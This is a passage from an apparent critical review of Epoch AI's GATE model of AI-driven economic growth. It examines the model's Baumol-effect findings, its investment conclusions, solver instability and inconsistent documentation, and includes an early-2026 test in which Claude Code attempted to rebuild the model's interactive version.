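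GATE's most useful general pattern concerns the Baumol effect. The task formula shows that growth can be fast when AI can do only 30% of tasks, as long as it takes over new ones quickly. The remaining human tasks therefore don't have to keep growth near normal until AI can do almost everything. Potlogea and Ho had expected the acceleration to come later. The simulations could have confirmed this but did not, so the two had good reason to change their minds about how the bottleneck works.

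The argument against a larger change of mind is that much of the acceleration follows from assumptions shared by every run. Every task becomes automatable by default, digital workers need no robots, and firms use new systems at once. Potlogea and Ho write that they found significant accelerations "more often than not", but repeated runs of the same equations are not independent evidence. Epoch concedes in the technical paper that trying different parameter values cannot fully address the model's structural limitations. Benzell said that if the combined numbers give a silly result, either people should prepare for an explosion or some of the numbers are silly.

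Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that explosive growth is coming, and a model like GATE has a 90% chance of showing it if it is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. Seeing that result should raise the person's estimate only to 5.6%. If the chance of a false alarm were 30% instead of 80%, the estimate should rise to about 14%. These percentages are illustrative, but a model that nearly always produces a takeoff is closer to the first case.

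GATE's simulations are better evidence about bottlenecks than about the likelihood of explosive growth. They show what would happen if AI took over 12% of the remaining tasks each year, but provide little evidence that it will, because that pace comes largely from an automation curve whose shape Epoch chose for simplicity.

Potlogea and Ho's conclusion about investment depends more on the numbers. The world invests too little if the return on more spending is higher than the return people require, and a modest change in the numbers can reverse the answer. At the default settings, 25 trillion dollars a year is worth spending to bring automation forward by two years, but not by only one.

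A smaller increase in spending would be easier to justify, because the cost of adding chips rises steeply. But the essay reports only the planner's optimal spending, which is many times actual spending. It does not test whether a smaller increase, such as doubling today's investment, would pay off under a wide range of assumptions.

### Criticism from both directions

Potlogea and Ho's first reason for taking the simulations seriously is that some critics find GATE too aggressive and others find it too conservative. This would support a middle estimate if both groups were judging the same quantity and had identified errors of about the same size. But a model that predicted 10% growth in 2027 and one that predicted 60% would probably both attract both criticisms, so the criticisms don't show which model is closer to the truth.

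The objections also apply to different periods. Robot shortages and slow adoption would reduce growth soon after AI became capable of new work, while inventions outside computing could raise it for decades afterwards. If the model included both effects, growth might accelerate later than in GATE but eventually go further, rather than falling midway between the two groups of critics' views.

Errors in both directions are a good reason for uncertainty, and that is enough to support most of the essay's formal conclusion. Potlogea and Ho consider it overconfident to assign a probability below 1% or above 99% to growth of more than 30% a year being possible by the end of the century, which is a sensible but modest conclusion.

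It also does not address most of the published disagreement. The essay's example of a sceptic is Acemoglu, whose estimate covers ten years, not the rest of the century. Benzell and Fradkin's odds of one in a thousand apply only to 2027, and Benzell accepted some chance of an intelligence explosion within a few years. Potlogea and Ho say that confident sceptics dominate among economists and find their views increasingly puzzling, but name no economist who puts the chance for the century below 1%.

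### How far to trust the solver

GATE's results also depend on how well its solver finds the planner's best plan. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Ho called GATE's version of gradient descent "clunky" and warned that the add-ons can make the simulation especially unstable. This weakens the June 2025 essay, whose main evidence that the acceleration persists under extra restraints is the run with all three add-ons. The essay does not report checking whether the solver found the best plan in that run.

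According to the technical paper, Epoch checked the basic model and found that extending the calculation beyond 160 years made a negligible difference, and that different time steps gave similar answers if they were short enough. But the solver can stop after a fixed number of attempts, before it has found the best plan. Epoch says the interactive version typically displays an error warning when extreme settings cause the solver to fail, so some failures might go unnoticed.

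The paper's appendix still contains a second drafting note, besides the one about inferior plans. According to the note, Erdil said that GATE's problem differs slightly from those economists usually solve and needs a different method. The note suggests discussing this. The appendix contains neither explanation. Golub had asked for at least a short account of the method in the main text, but Epoch left the account in the appendix.

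Golub also found the graphs in the interactive version too jagged and suggested smoothing them, as long as Epoch disclosed it. Part of the jaggedness may come from how the solver divides up work. When it assigns digital workers, it represents the economy's tasks by 20 points, each covering 5% of them. If AI took over tasks in blocks of that size, each block between 10% and 30% of tasks automated would raise output by up to 10 to 12%. Growth would then be above 20% in a year when AI took over two blocks, and about half that in a year when it took over one. The solver uses a finer grid of 100 points for human workers and for adding up the tasks, so the real jumps may be smaller. Even so, growth over several years is more reliable than the figure for 2027 alone. Smoothing the graphs would hide the jumps without making the calculation more accurate.

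Besides having a run that never finished, Greenblatt found the simulations slow, although the paper says results come in real time. At first he thought the website was broken, because nothing clearly showed that a run was in progress.

The growth surge probably doesn't come from the solver, since calculating by hand with the task formula gives a similar figure. The planner's $25 trillion of investment is harder to confirm, because it depends on trade-offs between decisions over many years, which can only be worked out with the full calculation.

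### After the release

In March 2025, Epoch promised a follow-up technical paper on GATE's predictions "in the near future" and planned to update the model regularly. The essay that Potlogea and Ho published three months later discusses some of those predictions, but from only a few runs. In late November 2026, Epoch's documentation still listed an analysis of which settings matter most as future work and referred readers to the original paper for details. It also kept the original starting values for 2025, including the figure for the largest training run, an estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra.

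That version of the documentation no longer mentions a playground, Epoch's name for the interactive version of the model, though it still credits the people who built it. It also omits the earlier advice to check strange results by changing the settings slightly, but keeps the warning that the solver can give unreliable results.

Epoch AI now lists Erdil as a former employee, but it has kept a connection to growth economics through other people. Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, Justified Posteriors, introduced the economist Philip Trammell as being from Epoch and Stanford in an October 2026 episode about a global AI treaty and self-improving AI.

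In February 2026, Ho used GATE to test whether AI could do parts of his own job. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a copy of the interactive version. Claude Code had access to the technical paper and the original web page, and Ho described the graphs it should produce and the range of each parameter. Because GATE has more than forty parameters and an unstable solver, he guessed that the task would take several days for a person who knew the paper and could experiment with the original.

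In Ho's early 2026 test, which took no more than an hour of his time, Claude Code quickly produced a working website, but many of the site's results were far from the official version's. Its growth figures were much too low, and it had no feature for comparing scenarios. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on its first try by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by about late 2027. He expected the economic calculations to be harder to reproduce than the website.

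A copy built from the published descriptions could also help to check GATE itself, but those descriptions disagree. For software research, the documentation lists a ratio of λ to φ of 1.25 and a λ of 0.14, which imply a φ of about 0.11. The technical paper uses a φ of 0.32. Once software had become a hundred times as efficient, constant spending would keep improving it by 21% a year with the lower φ and by 8% with the higher one. The difference would hardly affect growth in 2027, but over several decades, copies built from the two descriptions could give quite different results.
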